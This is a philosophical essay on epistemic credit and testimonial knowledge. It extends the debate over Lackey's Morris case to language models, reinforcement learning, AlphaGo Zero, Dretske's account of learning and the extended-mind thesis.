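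The goal, like Riggs's rescue of the child from the river, shows that an easy success can still be someone's own. But this does not yet answer Lackey, who says her argument never assumed that only one person can deserve credit. Two people can run an experiment together, or pool what they know about birds to identify a golden eagle. Someone who researches a doctor's background before consulting her may deserve some credit for the true belief he gets from her. Like Turri, Lackey wants to know what "appropriately involved" means if it is to exclude people in Gettier cases.

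Sosa had compared the hearer to a quarterback whose touchdown pass is both his own accomplishment and the team's. Lackey also doubts that this comparison fits Morris. She answers that he is more like a quarterback who knows not to throw to an opponent or into the crowd, but has no idea that the teammate who catches the ball is well placed to catch it.

Neither comparison fits Morris exactly. Greco's scorer can see the goal, while Morris depends on the passerby to tell him where the tower is. Lackey's quarterback throws the ball away, while Morris has to understand an answer and use it. Blind football is closer, because a sighted guide stands behind the goal and calls out to direct the attackers. The scorer, not the guide, gets credit for scoring, but it would be a mistake to praise his eyesight, because the guide located the goal for him.

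In *A (Different) Virtue Epistemology* (2012), Greco considers the objection that no account of attribution can do everything his theory requires. He now asks whether ability contributed to a success in the right way, rather than how large a part it played. Roughly, the right way is one that would regularly meet people's needs for information. Morris's method of asking a local for directions would regularly do so, but Roddy's method of looking at a sheep-shaped object that happens to have a real sheep behind it would not.

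Greco's condition improves on measuring contributions, since Morris's contribution is small on any measure. But a signpost also regularly meets people's needs for information, and it has no successes of its own. We can therefore use the condition to separate flukes from other successes to which someone's abilities contributed, but not to determine how much of a success those abilities account for, which was Lackey's other worry about Morris.

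### Partial credit

Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio compare the usual picture of credit to a cake. A fixed amount of responsibility for a success is divided among the factors that contributed to it, and the success is creditable to someone only if her competence gets a big enough slice. On this picture, the more the passerby's expertise contributes, the less credit is left for Morris. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio point out that the picture assumes causes can be compared on a common scale, which philosophers of science have found problematic. If credit is not a fixed quantity, the passerby's expertise does not reduce Morris's credit.

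Sosa holds that animal knowledge requires only partial credit, and that people in ordinary Gettier cases do not get even that. Lackey disagrees. In one of her examples, Nolan sees what look like two sheep beside a rock and concludes that there are two sheep in the field. One of them is a goat that the farmer has dressed up for Halloween, but a second sheep is behind the rock. Nolan is right partly because he saw a real sheep, so he seems to deserve partial credit, yet he does not know that there are two.

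A defender could reply that Nolan deserves credit for only half of his belief, whereas a hearer deserves partial credit for the whole of hers. Lackey doubts that this distinction is clear, and offers another case to which it would not apply. Isabella spends three days on a long mathematical proof. Her roommate secretly removes a negation sign from one step after the first day and adds one to a step after the second. By chance the two changes cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. Her conclusion is a single, simple belief, and she would not have reached it without days of competent work. She therefore deserves partial credit for the whole of it, but she does not know that it is true.

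The case shows that partial credit is not enough for knowledge. It also suggests that the people someone relies on must respond to the fact in question, as a working thermometer responds to the temperature of a room. If the Sears Tower had been three blocks west, the passerby would have said so, and Morris would have believed her. Catherine's second change, by contrast, did not depend on what the first had done to the proof, or on whether the conclusion was true. If she had put the sign in another step, Isabella might have reached a false conclusion just as confidently.

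Defenders of the Credit View can use this difference to separate testimony from Gettier cases, but it is mostly a difference between the passerby and Catherine. Morris cannot claim credit for the passerby's knowledge of Chicago, though his success depends on it.

### An ability that two people share

McMyler (2012), in *Responsibility for Testimonial Belief*, accepts that part of what is needed lies outside the hearer. Lackey had considered whether the hearer's competence might fully explain part of a belief's correctness, or partly explain all of it. McMyler adds the possibility that a competence that is only partly the hearer's fully explains all of it. On this view, full credit for Morris's being right goes to a social ability that he and the passerby exercise together.

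McMyler takes the idea of a social ability from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. Reid held that giving and receiving testimony, like making promises and giving commands, requires another intelligent being and can't be broken down into things a mind could do alone. McMyler's evidence is how people respond to challenges. If someone disputes what Morris says about the tower, he can refer the challenger to the woman who told him. A person who relies on her own eyes or inferences has no one to refer the challenger to, so she must defend her belief herself or give it up. The same is true of a hearer who treats a speaker's words only as evidence, for example by working out from a colleague's excuses that the trains are late.

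Lackey had objected to Sosa's version of this idea, in which most of the credit goes to a competence of the wider community. If Morris had asked someone who always confuses the Sears Tower with the John Hancock building, he would have been wrong even though the community was just as competent, so it seems better to credit the individual passerby. McMyler can answer this objection because, on his view, part of the ability belongs to the particular speaker, and a confused speaker lacks that part. But then the success belongs to Morris and the speaker together, because both were needed.

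Greco has come to a similar view. Ólafsson reports that Greco's *The Transmission of Knowledge* (2020) distinguishes generating knowledge for oneself from receiving it, and credits successful transmission to the joint agency of speaker and hearer. The speaker must know something and assert it in order to share that knowledge. The hearer must understand and share this intention, and the two must act together to carry it out.

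Ólafsson objects that people often learn things they did not want to know. If someone spoils a film by announcing that Dumbledore dies, the hearer learns this without sharing the speaker's intention. Ólafsson compares this to a quarterback who hurls the ball at a teammate's head. The teammate catches it to protect himself, and the pass is complete even though he did not cooperate. Greco could count every exchange of words as joint action, but then joint action would be too trivial to explain why anyone deserves credit.

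Ólafsson proposes a weaker requirement. If someone knows a thing through testimony, there must be a creditable success somewhere in the chain of people who passed it on, but it need not be the hearer's. For example, a farmer tells a journalist that he sells peppers every day from sunrise to sunset. The journalist writes an article about it, which Elsa reads over lunch, and she correctly concludes that the farmer is selling peppers now. The farmer's knowledge of his business is the main reason that Elsa is right. The first success in a chain need not amount to knowledge, as long as someone got in touch with the facts through ability. This allows for speakers who pass on knowledge they don't have themselves, such as a teacher who accurately presents a theory she doesn't believe.

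This proposal still connects knowledge with credit, but it drops the claim that the credit must be the knower's. Accepting it therefore means conceding the main point of Lackey's example, that a person can know something without having done much to get it right. Morris's own success was finding out where the tower was, by asking a sensible person and understanding her answer, but it was the passerby who had worked out where things are in Chicago.

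### Systems that learn from human text

Language models depend on other people's words far more than Morris does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers build them in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in books, articles and websites that often total trillions of words. In posttraining, developers train it further on examples of good responses and on people's rankings of its answers. When such a model correctly states the date of a treaty, the historians who established the date seem to have a better claim to the success than the model does.

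Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, defend a general view that supports this judgment. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what many others have learned, and they argue that people should not think of the models mainly as intelligent agents. On this view, a model is more like a guidebook to Chicago than like Morris, and its correct answers are successes of the people who found things out and wrote them down. On Ólafsson's proposal, someone who consults the model can also gain knowledge from it, provided that a person further up the chain had the relevant success.

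A model also does not seem able to share credit with its sources in the ways McMyler and Greco describe. Most of the writers were not telling the model anything, and they and the model had no shared intention. In pretraining, a sentence is evidence about which words tend to follow others. Learning from it is closer to using a speaker as a measuring instrument than to taking her word for something.

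But even if a model learned only from human text, it does not follow that people had already produced each of its correct answers. A child may learn long division entirely from her teacher, but when she divides two numbers the teacher has never seen, she finds the answer herself. Millière and Buckner identify a similar mistake, the redescription fallacy. Because pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, some people infer that predicting tokens is all it does, and that it therefore cannot reason. This confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Farrell and colleagues may be right about how large models work in society, and some of the models' answers could still be their own successes.

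### Stored and derived answers

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a giant database and giving the matching reply. Whoever filled the database would deserve the credit for all of its successes. Millière and Buckner say that language models are not literally Blockheads. The models memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and they can memorise only a limited amount.

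*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates the limit on what a model can store. The researchers trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so anything a model retained was memorised. The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers set by training). At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes, a tiny fraction of a training text of trillions of words. Such a model cannot store most of that text, though this does not show whether it stored any particular answer.

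Novel wording does not show that a model derived its answer either, because a model can state a memorised date in a sentence that no one has written before. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptical view, on which models succeed by interpolation. They do well on cases close enough to their training examples but do not generalise reliably beyond them. Sceptics point out that superficially rewording a task can make a model's performance collapse. To find out whether a model has learned a procedure, researchers need to know something about the text it was trained on.

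Ruis, Mozes, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much each document in a 2.5-billion-token sample of the models' pretraining data had influenced particular answers. They compared factual questions with three kinds of simple mathematical problem.

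For each factual question, the models relied on a mostly distinct set of documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For the mathematical problems, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on answers to other problems of the same kind. The most influential documents usually did not contain the answer or the results of the intermediate steps, but many showed how to solve such problems using formulae or code.

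The study is good evidence that the models were not simply looking up answers to the mathematical problems. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers estimated the influence of documents without retraining the models, and examined only a sample of the data. The models are also now old, and the problems were easy. The procedures were in text that people had written, so the models still depended on others, for a method on the mathematical problems and for answers in the other case.

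Experiments on grammar give researchers more control. Millière and Buckner describe a test in which a model is given "The keys to the cabinet" and researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would give "is" the higher probability. In a 2025 study that Millière and Buckner cite, Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which the subject stood right next to its verb. The models still chose the right verbs in new sentences where many words separated the two. They had no such examples to copy, so they must have extended a rule beyond the cases they learned it from.

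Lasri and colleagues (2022) tested whether models use such information or merely contain it. When they erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, its verb agreement got worse. Together, these experiments make it hard to treat all correct grammar as repetition. They provide much less evidence about how often a current model derives its answer to an ordinary question, because its training data is enormous and may contain the question.

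A model's answer most resembles Morris's when it states a particular fact that it could not have worked out, such as the year of a treaty. The model is right because its sources were right, and if they had all given another year, it would probably have given that year too. The model contributes by understanding the question and retrieving the right item, much as Morris contributed by asking and understanding. The case is different when a model applies a procedure to work out a sum whose answer nobody has written down. Its sources can take credit for the procedure, as a teacher can, but they did not do the sum. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for its successes, may further reduce its dependence on sources.

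Many answers combine information from others with the system's own work. Lackey describes someone who can see for herself that a bird is a hawk but needs an expert to tell her that it is a Harris's hawk. Similarly, a model that gives the number of years between two treaties may take the dates from historians and do the subtraction itself. A researcher could check this by training a model on text in which one of the dates is wrong. If the model does subtract, its answer will be off by the same number of years as the date.

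## Does it matter how the competence was acquired?

A model that takes a procedure from text and one that finds it by practising may solve the same problems equally well, so it is not obvious why they should get different credit. Imagine four birds that peck at red pellets and ignore everything else. The first is a wild bird that learned to do this because the red pellets it tried tasted good. The second is a hatchling that does it from birth because its ancestors did well by eating red berries. The third is a robot that an engineer designed to do it. The fourth does it because a surgeon implanted a device that makes it peck at anything red. All four find the same pellets at the same rate, so if only some deserve credit, their histories may be the reason.

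### Why Dretske thought learning was special

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave learning a special role in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He wanted to show how an animal's beliefs can explain its behaviour when events in its nervous system already explain how its body moves. As Stich explains in *Building Belief* (1990), Dretske begins with indication. One state indicates a second if the first would not have occurred without the second. In most neighbourhoods a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but not where animals regularly press the button.

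Dretske adds the idea of a function to that of indication to explain how beliefs can be mistaken. Indication alone cannot explain this, because a bell that rings when nobody is there does not indicate a visitor. An internal state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. A designer gives the metal strip in a thermostat the function of indicating the temperature, but an animal's internal states can acquire such functions through learning.

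Stich illustrates this with a rat in a box, where pressing a bar produces food only when a light is on. Some state of the rat's visual system indicates the light, but before training it doesn't affect whether the rat presses the bar. After enough rewards, it causes the rat to press. The connection formed because the state indicated the light. If the state had come and gone regardless of the light, pressing the bar in that state would have produced food less dependably. Dretske concludes that the state now has the function of indicating the light and is therefore a simple belief.

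To explain how such a belief can matter, Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates them with the thermostat in his house, which turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, but it does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater instead of the washing machine. The structuring cause explains that, and it is what somebody did when setting up the system. Dretske's own example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

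The light triggers the rat's pressing, and biology can describe every step in between. What the rat's internal state indicated during training explains why that state leads to pressing rather than grooming. The thermostat is also wired as it is because of what its strip indicates, but only because a person knew this and used it. The rat can learn without anyone knowing what its visual states indicate. The robot bird's wiring likewise depends on the engineer's knowledge, and the implant on the surgeon's, while the wild bird's own experience with red pellets shaped its behaviour.

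The hatchling is a harder case. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reports Daniel Dennett's objection that Dretske has not explained why learning should count when evolution and design do not. An easy answer is that if they did count, thermostats and plants would be agents. Dretske's example is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, presumably because some internal state tracks the season. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying and suggests adding that an agent must have some independence from the information that went into its initial form. This requirement is a good reason to credit the wild bird with having found something out, but a weaker reason to deny that the hatchling's pecking is its own.

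Dretske's argument explains why the rat has its competence. Sosa addresses a separate question, whether a particular press succeeds through that competence, and his answer depends only on the rat's skill, condition and surroundings at the time.

Stich and Ludwig raise problems for Dretske. Stich points out that the switch that turns on the light also connects the bar to the food, so the rat's state indicates the light, the switch and the availability of food. He doubts that the notion of function can determine which of these the state represents. He has a similar worry about birds that learn to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies. Viceroy butterflies, which he takes to be harmless, look the same. The bird's internal state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, but where both are common it indicates only that a butterfly is one or the other. In a region with a few viceroys, there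 may be no fact about which of these the state indicates, and so no fact about whether a bird that avoids a viceroy has made a mistake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general version of this difficulty, called the disjunction problem. The problem matters for credit because success requires a standard, but that standard need not come from what the bird represents. If the bird's aim is to get food without eating anything foul, it misses a meal when it avoids a viceroy, whatever its internal state means.

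Ludwig objects that on Dretske's account, content comes too late to explain behaviour. By the time the rat's state has the function of indicating the light, it already causes pressing, so having this function cannot be why it came to do so. The explanation is only that the state indicated the light earlier. Ludwig also points out that a belief doesn't lead to one fixed movement. Someone who believes you have insulted him may hit you, plan revenge or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. These are serious problems for a theory of belief, but they do less to undermine the claim that the rat's own history explains its competence, since its earlier contact with the light still explains it.

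### Learning from consequences

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by supervised learning on labelled examples. Some pattern of activity in the network became correlated with pictures of pandas, and because of this correlation, training made the pattern cause the output "panda". AlexNet therefore seems to satisfy Dretske's conditions, but Butlin denies that it is an agent because, like a heart, it performs a function without pursuing a goal.

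In Butlin's view, AlexNet's learning is not sensitive to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. Labelling one picture does not affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system's actions change its situation, and the reward may come only after several actions.

Butlin's example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and changes in the score. DQN keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

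R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state.

Suppose in a game, picking up a coin earns 1 point and leads nowhere. Opening a door earns nothing, but leads to a room where one further action earns 10 points. Let γ be 0.9 and let all estimates start at zero. Once the system has learned that the action in the room is worth 10, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Repeated adjustments therefore raise the estimated value of opening the door towards 9, and the system comes to prefer the door to the coin because of what opening the door leads to.

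Butlin argues that this kind of history makes a system an agent, and that the system remains one even if engineers stop its learning after training. He also considers a mimic, a second system trained by supervised learning to do what DQN would do on every screen. The mimic has the same dispositions as DQN, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because instrumental value explains its moves only by explaining where its training data came from.

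The mimic is to DQN roughly as a language model is to the people who wrote its training text. The mimic didn't learn for itself that the door was worth opening, as DQN did. That doesn't make it incompetent, since Sosa would credit even a puppet with a good performance. If the mimic also played well on screens that were not in its training data, it would be like the child who divides numbers her teacher has never seen.

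By Butlin's standard, a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its predictions during training do not affect what it reads next. A model that practises on long problems and gets a reward at the end seems more likely to qualify. Each step it writes becomes part of its input for later steps, so an early step can be valuable because of those it makes possible.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that the meaning of a language model's outputs comes from people. He distinguishes intrinsic intentionality, where a thought is about something for the thinker herself, from derived intentionality, which depends on someone else's interpretation. A person who thinks there is a dog in an empty yard is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only malfunctioning, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use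 it. Keshet considers language models to be like the thermometer because they learn statistical relations among tokens, their training objective doesn't encode truth, and picking among likely tokens at random isn't deciding anything. He extends the argument to models that write out intermediate steps, and to models that take images or sound, which he thinks still rely mostly on associations in text.

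This argument depends partly on Keshet's claim that a model learns from human text without sampling outputs of its own. That is true of pretraining, but in reinforcement learning a model samples its own attempts, and their results change it. People choose the rewards, but an experimenter also chose when the rat's bar would deliver food, and the rat still learned about the light for itself. Keshet's better reply would be that the rat wants the food, while a model's reward is a number that need not matter to it at all. This may well count against holding models morally responsible, which is Keshet's main subject. It counts less against crediting them with competence, and Keshet accepts that their outputs can be correct or incorrect.

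### Competence without a history

Dretske's and Butlin's views both imply that two systems can be exactly alike now but differ in whether they act. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks and talks as Davidson does and seems to greet Davidson's friends. Davidson held that Swampman could not recognise them, because he had never met them. Butlin mentions the case as an objection to theories that require a history of learning, but he accepts that a Swampman would not be an agent at first.

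The objection is more persuasive about skill than about recognition. Suppose the lightning copies an expert archer, and the copy picks up a bow and hits a target. She would have aimed further left if the target had been further left, and she would have allowed for a stronger wind. Her shot resembles the original archer's in every respect that made the original's shots apt. It would be strange to deny that her hit was due to her skill just because she had had it for only a minute. Ludwig makes a similar point about reasons. If we became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain what he did by what he wanted and believed.

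Unlike the original, the copy cannot take credit for years of practice, and if she thinks she won a medal last year, she is wrong. The lightning caused her to have the skill, but she shot the arrow.

Innate competence supports the same point with a real case. A spider can build a sound web without having seen one. If a success were the spider's own only when it came from learned competence, its first web would not qualify, but a later one might if the spider had learned something in the meantime. We can instead say that the spider builds the web through its own competence, and that evolution explains why it has that competence.

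Dretske could accept this about webs and still insist that only learning makes an internal state a belief. But even that requirement on a machine's history may be too strict. According to *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a system may have an internal state before that state represents anything. Engineers could therefore build in states that would acquire particular meanings once the machine began to interact with its surroundings.

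### Carter on implanted beliefs

Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp has an implanted device that gives him only true beliefs about the temperature. Lehrer says Truetemp lacks knowledge because he has no belief that his source is reliable, while Greco and Pritchard say he lacks it because the device is not integrated with his other abilities.

Carter, in *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, answers both proposals by improving the device. A "Deluxe" version also compels Truetemp to believe that his source is reliable and to base his temperature beliefs on that belief. A "SUPER-Deluxe" version rewires him so that the new disposition is integrated as well. Carter thinks Truetemp still knows nothing about the temperature, and that a better device could satisfy any similar condition we added. On his view, Truetemp lacks autonomy because the device has bypassed his own abilities. In *Autonomous Knowledge*,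 Carter makes autonomy a separate requirement for knowledge. Sylvan, in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, takes the book's boldest claim to be that autonomy neither entails nor follows from any epistemic condition on knowledge.

Carter supports a historical requirement with the case of Ann and Beth, who are psychologically identical. Both believe that Cicero's scribe was called Tiro. Ann read it in a book, but scientists brainwashed Beth to make her match Ann. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carter holds that Ann knows this and Beth does not, because only Ann exercised autonomy.

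This kind of autonomy differs from the kind that matters for moral responsibility. Someone who freely takes hallucinogenic drugs and then crashes a car is responsible for the crash, though he would not be if someone had forced him to take them. But Truetemp would not gain knowledge merely by having paid for his operation, because arranging to get a reliable implant is not a way of finding out the temperature.

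Bypassing a person's cognitive competences is not enough by itself to rule out knowledge. Carter imagines a version of the case in which Truetemp can easily reject a belief the device gives him, but examines it freely, discovers that the mechanism is reliable, and keeps the belief. Carter thinks Truetemp may well have knowledge in this version. His final condition is therefore that a belief is not autonomous if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed or preempted her cognitive competences and, as a result, she cannot easily enough give it up.

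This condition does not clearly support Carter's verdict about Beth. If Ann could give up her belief about Tiro after reading a better book, then Beth, whose psychology is the same, presumably could too. Her belief would then meet the condition despite the brainwashing. Carter could add that the scientists are ready to restore the belief, but then Beth's present situation would differ from Ann's, and the case would no longer show that history alone matters.

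The SUPER-Deluxe device raises a similar doubt. If integration means being responsive to correction, a device that forces Truetemp to believe its readings no matter what else he learns has not integrated anything. If his new disposition does respond to his other evidence, the device no longer compels him, and the competence is plausibly now his, however he acquired it.

Carter's mention of preemption creates a different difficulty. He includes it to exclude a device that surgeons install in an infant before she has any competences to bypass. But evolution can also preempt competences. Suppose infants are born expecting objects to go on existing when out of sight, and can never lose this expectation. It would fail the test just as the beliefs produced by the device do, although it seems a good candidate for innate knowledge. Carter could treat inborn dispositions as competences themselves,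 so that nothing has preempted them. He would then need to explain why a device present from birth could not be a competence too.

The four birds suggest that the ability to revise a competence matters more than how it was acquired. If the red pellets turn bitter, the wild bird will stop eating them. The bird with the implant will keep pecking if the device overrides what the bird tastes, and the pecking is then hardly its own. If the device only gave the bird an initial tendency that it can unlearn, the bird is in much the same position as the hatchling. A history of learning is good evidence that a system can adjust, since it has already done so. But a system can learn and then lose the ability to learn more, as DQN does when engineers freeze it, and a Swampman can adjust without having learned anything.

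### A player without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, lets us test these views on a machine. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, first learned from human games and later beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules of Go. It started by playing at random and improved by playing against itself.

Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, guided by a neural network that suggested moves and estimated who would win. DeepMind's algorithm then adjusted the network's suggestions towards the moves the search had favoured, and its estimates towards the actual results. The improved network made later searches better, which gave it better examples to learn from.

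Human players therefore cannot take credit for AlphaGo Zero's moves in the way the historians in the previous section could take credit for the date a model gives for a treaty. The engineers deserve credit for a system that could learn Go, because they chose the learning method and the form of the search, but they did not supply its judgment of particular positions. On Dretske's account, features of the network came to control its moves because they tracked features of the board that mattered for winning, and nobody had to know what those board features were.

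Butlin's distinction applies less neatly to AlphaGo Zero. Each adjustment to its network resembles supervised learning, since every position has a target. But the targets come from the program's own searches and games, so training as a whole depends on what moves lead to. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin argues that a system that searches ahead using a model of its environment may reasonably count as acting for reasons. AlphaGo Zero does this, although its programmers gave it the rules it uses to search.

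If someone copies the finished program onto another computer, the copy has never played a game, but it is not a Swampman, because the original's training explains why it plays as it does. On Butlin's view, it could still qualify as an agent. On the view that only present structure matters, the copy's wins are its own because it finds good moves in positions nobody has shown it. The copy's different history affects who gets credit for discovering a strategy, but there is no good reason to think it affects whether the copy's next win comes from its competence.

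### New abilities or old ones?

AlphaGo Zero started with random play, so it clearly acquired its skill in training. Language models usually begin reinforcement learning after pretraining on human text, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives them new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compares base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, in which rewards came from answers that could be checked automatically. The comparison covers several model families and training algorithms, with problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning.

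The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given many attempts.

Reinforcement learning can make a model far more dependable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 per cent chance on eight of them and no chance on the other two. With one attempt per problem, the base model's expected score is 5 per cent and the trained model's is 72 per cent. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model has about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of solving each one, while the trained model cannot score above 80 per cent.

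Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used, and concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training achieves. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, could introduce new patterns of reasoning.

However, one correct answer among many attempts is weak evidence of ability. A model that guessed at random among 100 possible answers would have about a 92 per cent chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Guessing is a poor explanation of success on coding problems because a random program almost never works, and the analysis of the models' reasoning is also evidence against guessing. But some of a base model's rare successes in mathematics could be accurate without being adroit, like the poor tennis player's ace.

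A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually write any proof. It is therefore more useful to ask how many attempts the base model would need to produce an answer than whether the answer was already present in it. A solution that appears once in 100 attempts was within the base model's reach, but one that would appear once in a trillion was not.

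*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the opposite claim to Yue and colleagues for training with a curriculum, which in machine learning usually means easier problems before harder ones. Both claims could be true. If a model never solves a hard problem, it never gets a reward it could learn from. Easier problems may first make the necessary steps more common, until the model begins to combine them and sometimes solves the hard problem. The 2025 results therefore apply to the training methods Yue and colleagues examined, and do not show that reinforcement learning can never extend what a model can do.

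Training may create a competence even when it only makes existing successes more frequent. If practice brings an archer from 1 hit in 100 shots to 90, she has gained a reliable skill, even though she could already make every movement it requires. Likewise, a base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts becomes reliable at it when training makes those successes frequent. The model's own attempts helped to produce that reliability, whereas a model that gains new ways of reasoning through distillation gets them from its teacher.

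## Can a tool be part of the system that earns the credit?

Practice makes an archer more reliable by changing her, and training does the same for a model. People can also become more reliable by using tools. Hardly anyone can multiply 987 by 789 in her head, but most people can do it with pencil and paper, and a man whose memory is failing can keep his appointments by writing them in a diary. The paper and the diary seem to be part of the setting. If so, some of the credit for these successes doesn't belong to the people who use them. Several philosophers of mind think instead that a tool can literally be part of someone's mind, so that whatever it contributes to a success is her contribution too.

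### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and sets off. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, since the address was already in her memory. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what biological memory does for Inga.

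Clark and Chalmers rely on the parity principle. Under this principle, if part of the world does a job that we would readily call thinking or remembering had it happened inside a head, that part of the world is part of the person's thinking or remembering. To apply this to Otto, we imagine that the notebook's contents are in his skull and that he retrieves them exactly as he does now. If we would call that store part of his memory, we need a better reason than location to exclude the notebook. Extended thinking also affects credit, according to *The Extended Mind*. People sometimes act on the world in order to think better, as a Tetris player does when she rotates a block to see whether it will fit, and the paper argues that such actions call for a "spread of epistemic credit".

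Critics object that notebooks are unlike human memory, which fades and fills gaps with guesses. Rowlands thinks these critics mistake the principle for a test of how similar outer processes are to inner ones. Wheeler, in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, explains that the right comparison is between Otto with his notebook and an imaginary inner system that works the same way, rather than between Otto and Inga. This answers the objection but makes the principle less persuasive. If Otto had to find an inner page and read the address off it word by word, it is not obvious that we would call this remembering.

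Wikforss (2014), in *Extended Belief and Extended Knowledge*, separates two claims within the hypothesis of extended cognition. The first is that some cognitive processing extends beyond the skull, as it might when someone multiplies on paper. The second, more radical claim is that ordinary mental states such as beliefs do too. Someone can accept the first claim without thinking that Otto believes anything about the museum before he looks it up. The first claim is enough for many questions about credit, because they concern how a success came about.

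If a notebook can store its owner's beliefs, perhaps a phone can too. *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge* (2014) argues that people who routinely use mobile internet would then have millions of beliefs, including the birth dates of Moroccan politicians and the coordinates of villages in southern Indonesia. Clark has proposed conditions that would exclude such cases. The resource must be reliably available and usually consulted, and its user must accept what it provides more or less automatically and be able to get the information easily when she needs it.

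In *Varieties of Cognitive Integration*, Carter and Kallestrup test these conditions on Telo, who keeps a phone book in his desk drawer. He does not qualify, because he uses it only occasionally and has to go to his desk for it. If he starts to carry it everywhere and trusts every entry, he meets all three conditions, but it is still absurd to say that he believes thousands of numbers he has never looked at. Clark and Chalmers had tentatively suggested that the person must also have endorsed the information when it was recorded. Otto endorsed the museum's address when he wrote it down, but Telo has never considered most of the entries in his phone book.

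The philosopher Robert Rupert objects that endorsement is a conscious act inside the body, so this condition makes the body's boundary matter, which Clark and Chalmers wanted to avoid. Clark replies that human thinking can centre on the organism without staying inside it. If the question is about credit, the condition has another attraction, because Otto once found out where the museum was, whereas the people who compiled the phone book did all of that work for Telo.

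### Coupling and constitution

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that defenders of extended minds confuse coupling with constitution. Two things can be coupled, affecting each other in the right way, without one being part of the other. An astronaut's thinking depends from moment to moment on her oxygen tank, but the tank is not part of her thinking. Otto's remembering might depend on his notebook in the same way. Vaesen (2010), in *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4*, reports two differences that Adams and Aizawa find between cognition and what goes on in tools. Marks in a notebook have only derived content, like the reading on Keshet's thermometer. They also think the causal processes inside and outside the head are too different to form a single kind.

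The charge is fair against anyone who argues from coupling alone. The parity argument also depends on what the coupled object does. An oxygen tank inside the astronaut's head would still not be thinking, while a store of addresses there might count as memory. The requirement about content is also less damaging than it looks, because Clark and Chalmers are asking about Otto together with his notebook, and Otto can interpret what he reads. The notebook doesn't need beliefs of its own, just as a single neuron presumably has none. Adams and Aizawa can still deny that doing the same job is enough, which the parity principle assumes.

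Rupert holds that cognition is only embedded, meaning that thinking may be impossible without tools but still takes place entirely in the organism. Wheeler uses an experiment by Sparrow and colleagues (2011) to illustrate the difference. Participants typed forty trivia statements into a computer. Half the participants expected the computer to save the statements, and half expected it to delete them. Those who expected deletion later recalled more, whereas being told to remember the statements made no significant difference. People seem to remember less when they expect to be able to look the information up.

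On the embedded view, someone who can open such a file whenever she likes knows how to find the facts but does not know them until she looks. On the extended view, she knows them all along if the file is part of her memory. Wheeler admits that the actual participants may not qualify, because they could use the computer only during the experiment.

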